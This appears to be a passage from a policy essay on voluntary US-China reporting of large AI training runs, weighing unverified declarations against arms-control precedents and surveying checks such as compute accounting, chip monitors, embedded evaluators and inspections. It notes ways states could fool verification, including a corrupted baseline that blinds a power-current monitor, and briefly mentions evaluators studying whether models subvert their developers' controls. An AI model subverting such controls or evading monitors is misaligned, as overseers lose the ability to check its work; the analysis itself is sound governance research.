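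Measuring coverage by volume can also mislead. China's last plutonium declaration, 40.9 kg, is about 0.01% of the 379 tonnes that the other states declared for 2024. Its departure barely reduced the weight of plutonium declared, but it removed most of the exchange's value to anyone worried about China, because readers could already guess the British and French figures fairly well from one year to the next. AI returns should therefore be measured by how well they fill gaps in what readers know. By that measure, omitting one secret model could matter more than reporting all the released ones.

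If the United States and China each filed as reliably as the average Arms Trade Treaty member did for 2024, both would file in only 48% of periods (0.69 × 0.69). If they were as reliable as the treaty's core group, 49 of whose 53 members were still reporting eight years later, the figure would be 85%. The second figure is closer to what one should expect from two governments with plenty of staff. Both calculations assume that the two governments decide independently, but their decisions would be linked. Both would probably report when relations were good, and a quarrel would tend to stop both reports at once.

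### Why states report and why they stop

Nicolin and colleagues identify lack of political will, lack of capacity, and poor cooperation between agencies as the main obstacles to reporting. Officials also tire of filling in forms, especially when nobody has explained what the reports are for or seems to use them.

Most of these problems should affect an AI exchange less. Countries with frontier developers have enough officials to file a one-page return every six months. Cooperation between agencies could still be a problem, because expertise and authority sit in different agencies in Washington and Beijing. Reusing existing paperwork helps. For 2025, 41 of the 70 reporting members of the Arms Trade Treaty let its secretariat forward their report to the UN, so they could use one form for both schemes. New software seems to help less. Only about 8% of reports come through the treaty's online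 reporting tool. When the secretariat surveyed members about the reasons, only 20 states had answered by March 2026, but many of them said they preferred a document they could edit offline.

Political will is the harder problem. Governments seem to keep reporting when the return reassures others or reveals little. Japan has filed all 29 annual plutonium returns since the scheme began. It has no nuclear weapons but owns 44.4 tonnes of plutonium, and presumably wants to reassure its neighbours. Germany has reported no separated plutonium in the country for five years running, so it gives up nothing by reporting. Companies behaved similarly when they answered the Hiroshima framework's questions, which allowed general replies.

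China's record fits this pattern. By its own account, China has filed its biological declarations for decades but stopped filing its plutonium ones, so a general dislike of reporting can't be the whole explanation. A likelier explanation is that a rival can learn more from a plutonium total that rises every year than from a list of laboratories. This is a guess, since China hasn't given its reasons.

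An AI report would contain the more revealing kind of information. As long as each country's largest training runs roughly matched outside estimates, filing would be easy and the exchange might go on for years. A state would be tempted to stop when one of its developers had trained something far larger than rivals suspected, or was privately using a new model to speed up its own research. It is therefore plausible that states would report voluntarily in ordinary half-years, but least plausible in the half-years that other governments would most want to know about.

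States cannot remove that temptation, but they can make giving in to it more visible. They could agree to treat any return more than 30 days late as withheld and to name the government responsible. They should also avoid the Register's "rolling nil return", which lets a state with nothing to declare carry a blank return forward instead of filing a new one each year. In an AI exchange, an official should have to check every six months that there is still nothing to declare before signing a blank return.

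## What a report is worth when nobody can check it

A government that wants to hide a large training run can file a false report, which looks just like an honest one and attracts less attention than a missing one. The fifth premise is that other governments could still learn enough from reports they cannot check.

### Transparency and verification

Suppose France reports that Exemple IA, the invented company in the specimen entry, has finished a run of 1 to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Writers on arms control use four terms for what might happen around that report:

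- Transparency is the sending of the report, whether or not anyone can check it.
- Confidence-building is the purpose. France hopes that others will be less likely to misjudge its AI programme.
- Monitoring is watching. Germany could monitor Exemple IA's data centres by satellite even if France reported nothing.
- Verification is testing the report against evidence that France does not control, and then judging whether it is true.

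The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs treats transparency as a form of confidence-building, summarizing the case as "transparency builds trust". Transparency can build trust, but only if readers have some reason to believe what they are told.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The first is to check that a state's declared AI computing is what the state claims. The second is to check that the state has no undeclared computing, in known or hidden data centres. For a six-monthly return, this means checking the entries and then checking that none are missing. The second task is harder, and rivals would care about it more.

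### What a blank return is worth

Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a rival state has a large undeclared training run. The state then files a return that lists no runs. It would file the same return whether it had nothing to declare or was hiding a run.

In 1,000 cases like this one, the state would have a hidden run in 100. It would file a blank return in all 1,000, so the analysts could not rule out any of them. The chance of a hidden run is therefore still 10%.

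Now suppose the analysts also have an independent check that would find a hidden run half the time and never raises a false alarm. It finds nothing. That rules out the 50 cases in which it would have found the run, and leaves 50 hidden runs among 950 cases:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%

The fall from 10% to 5.3% comes entirely from the check, and would have been the same if the state had filed nothing. A second check of the same quality would lower the chance to about 2.7%, but only if it could catch what the first one missed. For example, a second satellite adds little if neither satellite can detect an underground data centre.

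The example assumes that every state with a hidden run would lie about it, but some governments would probably rather stay silent than put a lie in writing. If 20 of the 100 with hidden runs refused to file, 80 hidden runs would remain among 980 blank returns, and a blank return would lower the chance of a hidden run from 10% to 8.2%. A blank return is therefore worth a little when governments find lying uncomfortable, though less than a check that misses half of the hidden runs.

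A report that lists a training run is much more informative than one that lists none. The state could have left the run out, and a state without a large run seldom has a reason to invent one. Readers can therefore usually believe that a declared run exists, even if they doubt its reported size.

### Why arms reports need less checking

Nobody verifies Wassenaar reports either, but other parties have evidence of an arms delivery, starting with the buyer. The UN Register of Conventional Arms asks both importers and exporters to report. The UN office's *Ukraine. Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2022) calls this a "built-in verification mechanism". Wassenaar has no such mechanism because the buyers are outside the group and don't report to it. A member that doubted another's report could still compare it with what the buyer had reported to the Register.

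Researchers have made this comparison for the Register several times. SIPRI's *Arms Watch* covered the first returns, for 1992. *Developing the UN Register* (Chalmers and Greene, 1997) examined the returns filed in 1997, and *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (Wezeman, 2019) did the same twenty years later. SIPRI also published a quick check in 2015. The table includes only entries where both governments had filed a return.

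| Year of delivery | Study | Entries compared | Matched | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | SIPRI | 141 | 51 | 36% |
| 1996 | Chalmers and Greene | 96 | 40 | 42% |
| 2014 | SIPRI | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 2017, exporters' entries | Wezeman | 81 | 20 | 25% |
| 2017, importers' entries | Wezeman | 53 | 20 | 38% |

The studies used different standards, so the table does not show a trend. Wezeman accepted small differences in quantity, while the figure for 2014 counts only exact matches. In six other cases that year, both governments reported the delivery but gave different numbers. Even if those six count as matches, the two governments disagreed more often than they agreed.

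Most of the disagreements seem to have innocent explanations. SIPRI found no evidence of cheating in the first year, because it could explain every discrepancy in some other way. Germany, for example, counted a submarine as delivered to South Korea in 1992, when the two sides signed the papers, but the South Korean navy did not commission it until January 1993. The United States does not count weapons it leases to other countries, although the borrowers often do. Chalmers and Greene think some disagreement is healthy, since a perfect match may mean the two governments agreed in advance on what to write.

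Comparing the importer's and exporter's returns can still reveal what one return would miss. Hungary reported importing 100 tanks from Belarus in 1996, while Belarus reported no exports to Hungary. Australia declined to state how many missiles or launchers it had imported from the United States in 2017, but the American return listed four.

Sometimes neither the supplier nor the recipient reports a delivery. According to Wezeman, Russia and Belarus both failed to report at least four tanks that Russia supplied to Belarus in 2017, although the delivery was announced publicly and the tanks appeared in an exercise within months. Outside researchers can catch these omissions because weapons are visible and many people handle them. By the early 1990s, SIPRI had used public sources to compile a database of about 15,000 arms transfers. In its 2015 check, SIPRI noticed that the United States had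 reported delivering 20 F-16 fighters to Egypt in 2013, when other public sources indicated only eight. Britain had reported eight Typhoon fighters for Saudi Arabia in 2014, while the manufacturer's figure was 11.

These checks work less well for weapons that a country makes for itself. India's returns left out tanks and combat aircraft that it had assembled from Russian kits or built under licence. Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman (2020), in *Transparency in Arms Procurement*, conclude that the international reporting schemes do not provide enough information to assess arms build-ups, although many states have usable figures on procurement at home. AI training runs are also harder to check when a country carries them out itself, and they pose some further problems.

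| Outside check | Arms delivery | Training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another party with a record | The buyer | Nobody, unless the developer rents its chips |
| Something to see | A tank, aircraft or ship | The data centre, but not what it is computing |
| Independent researchers | Track deliveries through news, photographs and company statements | Estimate the computation behind released models, sometimes very roughly |
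| Later use | The weapon appears in exercises or a war | The model may never leave the company |

Chipmakers and electricity suppliers have some information about a data centre, but a developer can use the same chips and power to serve customers or to train a new model. The export half of an AI return is somewhat easier to check, because a foreign company that receives model weights or rents computing power has its own records. Its government could file a matching entry if the form also covered imports.

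### Battleships that were heavier than declared

The naval agreements of the 1920s and 1930s limited warships by their "standard displacement". Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, quotes the definition, which covers the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. No ship was ever in that condition, so foreign governments depended on the builder's calculations, much as they would depend on the developer's calculations for the FLOP total of a training run.

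A naval agreement signed with Britain in June 1935 allowed Germany to build a larger fleet. That November the German naval attaché in London gave the Admiralty the details of two new battleships, Scharnhorst and Gneisenau, including a standard displacement of 26,000 tons. Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025) reproduces the notification.

An internal German navy memorandum of February 1938 compared the notified figures with the true ones. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* has a translation. Ship "F" became the Bismarck.

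| Ship | Notified to Britain (tons) | Actual (tons) | Excess over the notified figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scharnhorst and Gneisenau | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% |
| "F" (Bismarck) | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |
| "H" (planned) | 43,000, 45,000 or 46,850 | 56,200 | 20% to 31% |

The navy seems to have been choosing between three false figures for the planned ship. The memorandum advised against reporting a larger tonnage than Britain, Russia or Japan was likely to publish, so that Germany would not be "held responsible for a race in armaments". That fitted Hitler's policy at the time. According to the transcript on the Battleship Bismarck Website, Admiral Raeder, the head of the navy, later testified that Hitler had wanted above all to avoid complications with England.

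The German navy lied selectively to Britain about the Scharnhorst. It gave the ship's true length and width, 226 by 30 metres, which a foreign observer could have estimated from a photograph. It understated how deep the hull sat in the water, which is much harder to see, giving 7.50 metres instead of 8.55. Britain also learned that the ship existed, since nobody can build a battleship in secret for long, but a developer could more easily conceal an entire training run.

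The deception lasted for years. The Press Association's *First Big Battleship Launched by Hitler* described the Bismarck as a 35,000-ton ship when Hitler launched it in February 1939. The British sank it in May 1941, and it had survived so much fire that the Daily Express (1941) asked whether Germany had lied about its weight. According to the trial transcript on PHDN, prosecutors at Nuremberg read out the captured figures on 27 November 1945, ten years after the notification of the Scharnhorst. A technical history on NavWeaps puts the Bismarck at 41,673 tons, almost exactly the secret figure.

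Italy's deception came to light sooner, and by accident. Its heavy cruiser Gorizia displaced about 11,700 tons, against a treaty limit of 10,000. In 1936 an explosion on board forced the ship into the British dockyard at Gibraltar, where officials could see that it was overweight.

### The Soviet biological declarations

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons from 1975, and secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. When members of the convention began exchanging declarations in 1987, the Soviet Union described laboratories doing permitted work but did not disclose its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

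Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989 and described it in detail. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private and sent experts to some of the sites. In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and Russia declared a past offensive programme that had run from 1946 to March 1992. By its own account, it had therefore broken the convention for 17 years and filed false declarations for five of them. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map in *Science* showing that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

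The US State Department has complained for years that Russia's later declarations fail to document what happened to the old programme. It also accuses Russia of still having an offensive programme, which Russia denies. More than thirty years of annual forms have not resolved the dispute, because the forms do not give anyone access to the military laboratories.

The German and Soviet cases are famous because the declarations were false, so they don't show how often governments lie. SIPRI, by contrast, found no cheating in the first UN Register. But the German and Soviet governments both lied about what their rivals most wanted to know, and neither exchange revealed the lie.

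### Reasons to understate, overstate or stay silent

A government with a lead in AI has reason to understate it to keep rivals from speeding up, the same motive the German navy had in 1938. The government may also want to keep a project out of public debate at home. The simplest method is to leave a training run out of the report. A subtler one is to leave a stage of training out of the count, which can bring a reportable run below the threshold.

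A government that is behind in AI may prefer to exaggerate its training compute, to impress investors and allies or to discourage a rival from trying to outpace it. The exaggeration would be hard to disprove, because the total FLOP used to train a model cannot be determined from its finished weights.

A government is often safest reporting nothing, because it can cite national security or commercial secrecy and avoid telling a lie that others might later expose. China has not explained why it stopped declaring its civil plutonium, and it has not had to defend a false figure.

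Readers cannot correct the reported figures when one state may be hiding a lead, another may be exaggerating and a third may be telling the truth. If every government understated its training runs by half, readers could double the figures. A government may also report false figures in good faith, because a developer that wants to avoid regulation could mislead it.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

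Governments could make their reports easier to believe by disclosing more. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they usually don't. Rivals will agree to limits only if each can see enough of the other's weapons programme to be sure that it is complying. But if one side sees too much, it may learn how to defeat the other. Often no level of openness is both high enough to reassure and low enough to be safe, and Coe and Vaynman regard this as the main reason arms control is so rare. According to a seminar summary from the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, information that shows a state is keeping an agreement can also reveal its other capabilities, or targets to attack.

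If an AI return gave a data centre's address, a foreign government could compare the building's size and power supply with the declared training run, but it could also plan sabotage or a cyberattack. The specimen entry therefore gives only the country, which makes it safer to send but harder to check. Every other field left out to protect the developer would also have helped a reader check the return.

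*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this problem for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Cooperation is hardest when outsiders cannot easily tell the two uses apart and the technology is spread widely through the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look closely at many sites, and they see much that has nothing to do with the agreement. AI has both features, because the same chips can train a chatbot or a military model, and they are in data centres that serve thousands of customers.

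The trade-off is milder for a voluntary return than for a treaty that limits training, because no state would be relying on the return to protect it from a rival's cheating. But an honest state that cannot prove its honesty still gets no more credit for a blank return than a dishonest one does. Barnett points out that even a state that carefully tracks all its own AI chips would have to prove to its rivals that it had no others, which is especially difficult if some might be at military sites. It also could not prove that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

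### When a true report makes a race more dangerous

A report could do harm even if everybody believed it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, then chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus care wins, and its level of care is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team can therefore improve its chance of winning by accepting more risk.

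How much risk a team accepts depends on its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 if it has no enmity, and at 0, the same as a disaster, if it has full enmity.

If two teams can see each other's capability, the leader's level of care is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, the chance of disaster is 10% if the lead is 0.9 and 80% if it is 0.2, because a team with a small lead has to cut most of its precautions to stay ahead. The danger is greatest when two bitter rivals learn that they are level.

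The next table gives the average chance of disaster in two versions of the two-team model. Capability varies more in the first, so it matters more relative to care.

| What each team knows | Full enmity, capability from 0 to 2 | Half enmity, capability from 0 to 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

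Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that information tends to increase the danger, and in both columns the teams are safest when they know nothing. But governments already know something about their own developers, so exchanging reports would move them from the second row to the third, which raises the danger in the first column and lowers it in the second. The general warning against information is therefore too broad to judge a report by.

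*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also assumes that states can give up safety for a better chance of winning. It finds that after disclosure, rivals that learn they are close give up more safety, while a state that learns it is well ahead can be more careful. Either effect can be larger, depending on the race.

In these simplified models, the race has one winner, every precaution slows a team down, and the teams cannot negotiate once they have seen each other's position. The information is also always true, whereas a report that nobody believes would make a race neither safer nor more dangerous. Still, the American and Chinese governments both describe AI as a competition, and their leading developers are not far apart, so accurate reports could well make both sides less careful.

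### The case for unchecked reports

The best reply to all this is that a lie can come out later. Signing a blank return turns a government's secret project into a lie to every other participant, and an intelligence service or a whistleblower could prove it. Baker and colleagues list whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence among the methods states could use soonest, because none of them needs new technology. They add that it is unclear how well whistleblowing would work, because that depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. A large training run involves many engineers, some of whom change jobs often, so a government could not be sure of keeping one secret.

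But exposure may take too long. Pasechnik defected two years after the first Soviet declarations. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate, the largest training runs would be about 21 times as large after two years, so a rival would be learning about an obsolete model.

A government that lies in its report may also go unpunished. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect negotiations. Its argument is about binding agreements, and a government would have even less to enforce if reporting were voluntary. But a government that caught its rival lying in a voluntary report would learn, at little risk, not to trust it with a treaty.

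Governments disclose more true information than the probability example might suggest. In the first UN Register, China reported delivering 106 artillery pieces to Iran, and Bulgaria reported delivering 210 to Syria. According to SIPRI, both countries had closely guarded such information, and nobody had published these deliveries before. Wezeman notes that, for 2017, France gave details of exports of more than 600 armoured vehicles, including numbers it had not disclosed elsewhere. Most of the Register's data is available from other sources, Wezeman adds, but it carries extra weight as an official statement. An AI return could likewise replace an outsider's rough estimate with an official figure.

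Some reports, such as notices of missile tests, are safe to believe because the sender would suffer from lying. Another example is a warning that a new model can find software vulnerabilities, since an attack on a foreign bank or power grid could also affect the sender's own country. False warnings would also make other states less likely to heed a real one.

The exchange would also have benefits that do not depend on the figures, such as regular contact between officials and a reason for each government to ask its own developers what they are training.

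### Which uses survive

| Use of the exchange | Does it work without verification? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping officials in contact | Yes | It does not depend on the figures |
| Agreeing on definitions | Yes | Officials find the unclear cases when they fill in the form |
| Learning about one's own developers | Yes | The government has to ask them before it files |
| Warning of an accident or a dangerous release | Mostly | The sender wants others to protect themselves, though it may play down its own fault |
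| Sharing notices about criminal customers | Mostly | No government wants to supply them, but one could wrongly name a competitor's client |
| Confirming that a rival has carried out a large run | Mostly | Few states would invent one, though the size may be wrong |
| Comparing two states' progress closely | No | Either could be hiding a run or exaggerating one |
| Ruling out a secret run | No | Honest and dishonest states file the same return |
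| Holding back together | No | Each side would be staking its security on the other's word |

The fifth premise therefore holds for about half of what an exchange might do. The proposal is supposed to help governments that underestimate a rival as well as those that overestimate one. An unverified report can correct an underestimate, because a government can usually believe a rival's admission. It does almost nothing to correct an overestimate, since the government has no reason to believe a denial. Without verification, the exchange would be better at delivering alarming news than reassuring news, which is awkward for its supporters because a government needs reassurance before it can safely slow down.

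## Checks that could be added to voluntary reports

States could check the return in several ways without turning it into a treaty, but the checks most likely to catch a hidden training run least resemble anything in Wassenaar. Three kinds of false report are useful for testing these checks. Exemple IA's government could omit the company's run. It could understate the run, reporting 1 to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the company had used 5 × 10²⁶. Or it could misstate the purpose, by describing a model for military hackers as a commercial assistant or by denying that the company uses the model for its own AI research.

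The table lists four checks, starting with the one that needs the least access.

| Check | Run left out | Run understated | Purpose misdescribed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public and commercial evidence | Seldom | Only by a very wide margin | No |
| Independent evaluators | Only at companies that let them look freely | Yes, if they see the developer's logs | Often |
| Devices on known chips | At that site, but not elsewhere | Yes, once the technology works | Partly |
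| Inspections | At the sites inspectors can visit | Yes, with access to records | Sometimes, through interviews |

### Evidence from outside

Governments can photograph a data centre from space, estimate its electricity supply or add up chip sales without anyone's permission. This evidence mostly reveals capacity. If each of Exemple IA's 20,000 chips draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the data centre needs 30 megawatts, and an analyst who sees a power supply of that size can estimate the number of chips. Even at full capacity, those chips could perform only about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six months, so a report of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run there in that time would have to be exaggerated.

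A blank return is much harder to disprove, because the same building could have spent the six months answering customers' questions instead of training a model. Chip sales data are even less useful for a large country. If a country has a million such chips and runs them at 40% of capacity, a six-month training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 16,000 of them, or 1.6%. Outside estimates of how a country uses its chips are unlikely to be that precise.

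Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to stronger methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that secret data centres may be hard to detect and recommends keeping track of chips instead, partly because few companies make them.

Intelligence agencies can find out more than satellites show and, like satellites, don't need the other state's consent. But a government that learns of a hidden training run from a spy may be unable to tell anyone else why it disbelieves the other state's report. A scheme like Wassenaar could accommodate outside evidence, since Wassenaar members can already compare each other's reports with whatever they know, but such evidence would rarely settle a dispute.

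### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 two leading American developers let outside evaluators work inside the company. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data, including figures on training compute and headcount. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models for the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that by October six METR employees had company equipment and desks.

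People with that access could probably check most of the specimen entry, but they could not publish the figures. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of information too commercially sensitive to share publicly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence it could not discuss.

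Even so, the arrangement exposed something close to an understated report. Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research by less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a less certain private version. The central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Only someone who had read both versions of the report could tell that the public wording,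 though not false, was close to being so.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers; Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave; and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models. Their access at OpenAI is narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

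| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls | Needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent proof, to publish what staff tell it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Covers one run in the first phase |
| Transluce (six weeks) | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Covers tests done after pre-training |
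| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it does not meet the pledge, and researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. The narrower scope is a serious weakness for checking a return, because an evaluator assigned to one training run may find that the run's reported total is wrong, or that the company uses the model for something it has not declared, but cannot tell whether there was another run.

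The terms have improved in other ways. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the company's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Under the November terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are competitors, but all four accepted METR as an evaluator in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

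A government could use such evaluators without exposing more secrets. It could add a field to the specimen entry where an evaluator would state that the figures matched the developer's logs. The evaluator would also state whether the company had let it look for other runs, because otherwise a foreign reader could mistake a check of one entry for a check of the whole return. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December, so most of the major American companies will soon have an auditor to ask.

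This is probably the most useful check that states could adopt voluntarily, though it would persuade allies more than rivals. Beijing may not have much trust in an American nonprofit invited by an American company, and Washington would presumably feel the same about a Chinese evaluator. A team from a third country would be more credible, but both governments would have to let foreigners see the figures their companies guard most closely. Evaluators at companies would also miss secret government projects, unless a company was doing the training.

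### The six layers

More intrusive checks would measure what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. They designed the layers to be largely independent, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own work for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
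| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, while trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work | Needs a separate computing cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
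| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence by their own means | Other states cannot easily check it |

The first three would give more precise evidence than the last three, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three until there is substantial further research. States could use the last three soonest.

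The layers have four jobs, which match the three kinds of false report fairly closely. Confirming that a developer produced a model as claimed would expose an understated run. Testing the model's properties might expose a misdescribed purpose. Finding an omitted run requires two separate searches, one for unexplained work in known data centres and one for undeclared data centres or large collections of chips.

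### Accounting for every chip

For known data centres, the most promising idea is what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, lets a verifier test samples of it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for an undeclared run. (One chip working for one hour is a chip-hour.)

Exemple IA's 20,000 chips provide about 87 million chip-hours over 182 days. At 40% of capacity, its pre-training would use 33 million and its reinforcement learning 42 million, leaving about 12 million unexplained. Even at full capacity, the unexplained hours would be enough for only 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a verifier could rule out a second run above 10²⁶ FLOP on those chips without knowing how the company used those hours.

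The calculation works only if the declared work really took 75 million chip-hours. If the chips had run at 80% of capacity, the same hours would have produced twice as much training, and the entry would understate it. The verifier would therefore rerun samples in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak them. The survey calls this requirement "a tall order", and the United States and China have no such data centre.

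The accounts also mean little if the operator has chips they don't cover. A registry would record each chip when it leaves the factory and track it to its owner. Servers around the world could confirm roughly where some chips are by timing their replies to signals, since a more distant chip takes longer to respond. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Chips sold before a registry began would have to be found and counted, and China and the United States already have a great many.

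Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. In some designs, an enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The survey estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

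A simpler device would limit how much data can enter and leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users in text, which takes little bandwidth, but could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. The device would work without inspecting anyone's code and would need only minor changes to existing technology. But it goes beyond checking a report, because it would physically limit the operator's ability to use its chips for large training runs.

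### Tests in 2026

Researchers have begun to test some of this technology. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into an AI chip with a coil placed outside it. A monitor trained on permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 disguised episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. These results are considerably better than *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested, since it judged that classifying work from power consumption would probably be difficult against a determined state.

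The monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitors on 20,000 chips would give more than 50,000 false alarms a day. Analysts could reduce the number by looking for many simultaneous alarms, since a large run would set off thousands. A more basic problem is that the monitor depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that an incomplete recording caused constant alarms, but that a corrupted one could make the monitor miss prohibited training without any sign of trouble. Someone other than the operator would have to supervise the recording.

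*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to monitor all the data entering and leaving a computing cluster, but explicitly leaves undeclared clusters to others. Two companies have also started pilots, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building network taps and a system for repeating computations on a rack of Nvidia chips, which is far smaller than a data centre. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the devices and publishes the results, including failures, which is a good way to find out which devices deserve trust.

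Checks on deployment face a different obstacle, the amount of computing they require. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. Such proofs could help show that the model a company uses internally is the one it declared. But producing a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as producing the answer, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), so for now the method suits occasional samples. The proof also does not show how the developer trained the model or what the user wanted the answer for.

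In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concluded that the main international proposals depend on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", including meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. The later tests have not changed that. A state could lend a few racks to a joint experiment, but would be much less willing to install foreign-approved devices throughout its best data centres.

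A joint experiment looks politically possible. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop tools that both trust. The countries would first have to turn general goals into specific, checkable claims, and the specimen entry already contains several such claims.

### Inspections

Inspectors could start work much sooner than most of the devices. They would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. A count gives the same kind of ceiling as a satellite estimate, but a far more accurate one. To find out what the chips had computed, inspectors would also need logs, interviews or devices. They could find undeclared data centres only if they also had the right to visit suspicious sites.

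Even a simple count would expose a site's layout, its security arrangements and perhaps its customers. Governments have rejected inspections over smaller concerns. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws a warning for AI from the talks of early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. They could not agree, so that summer they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground tests continued because a ban on them would have required inspections.

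*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a possible full system, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while keeping today's safe applications available. The coalition would also track AI chips to check that nobody was training outside its system of advance declarations and approval by inspectors. The agreement could address all three false reports if nearly all chips were counted. But a state that joined would give up the right to decide for itself whether a training run went ahead, which is far more than voluntary reporting requires.

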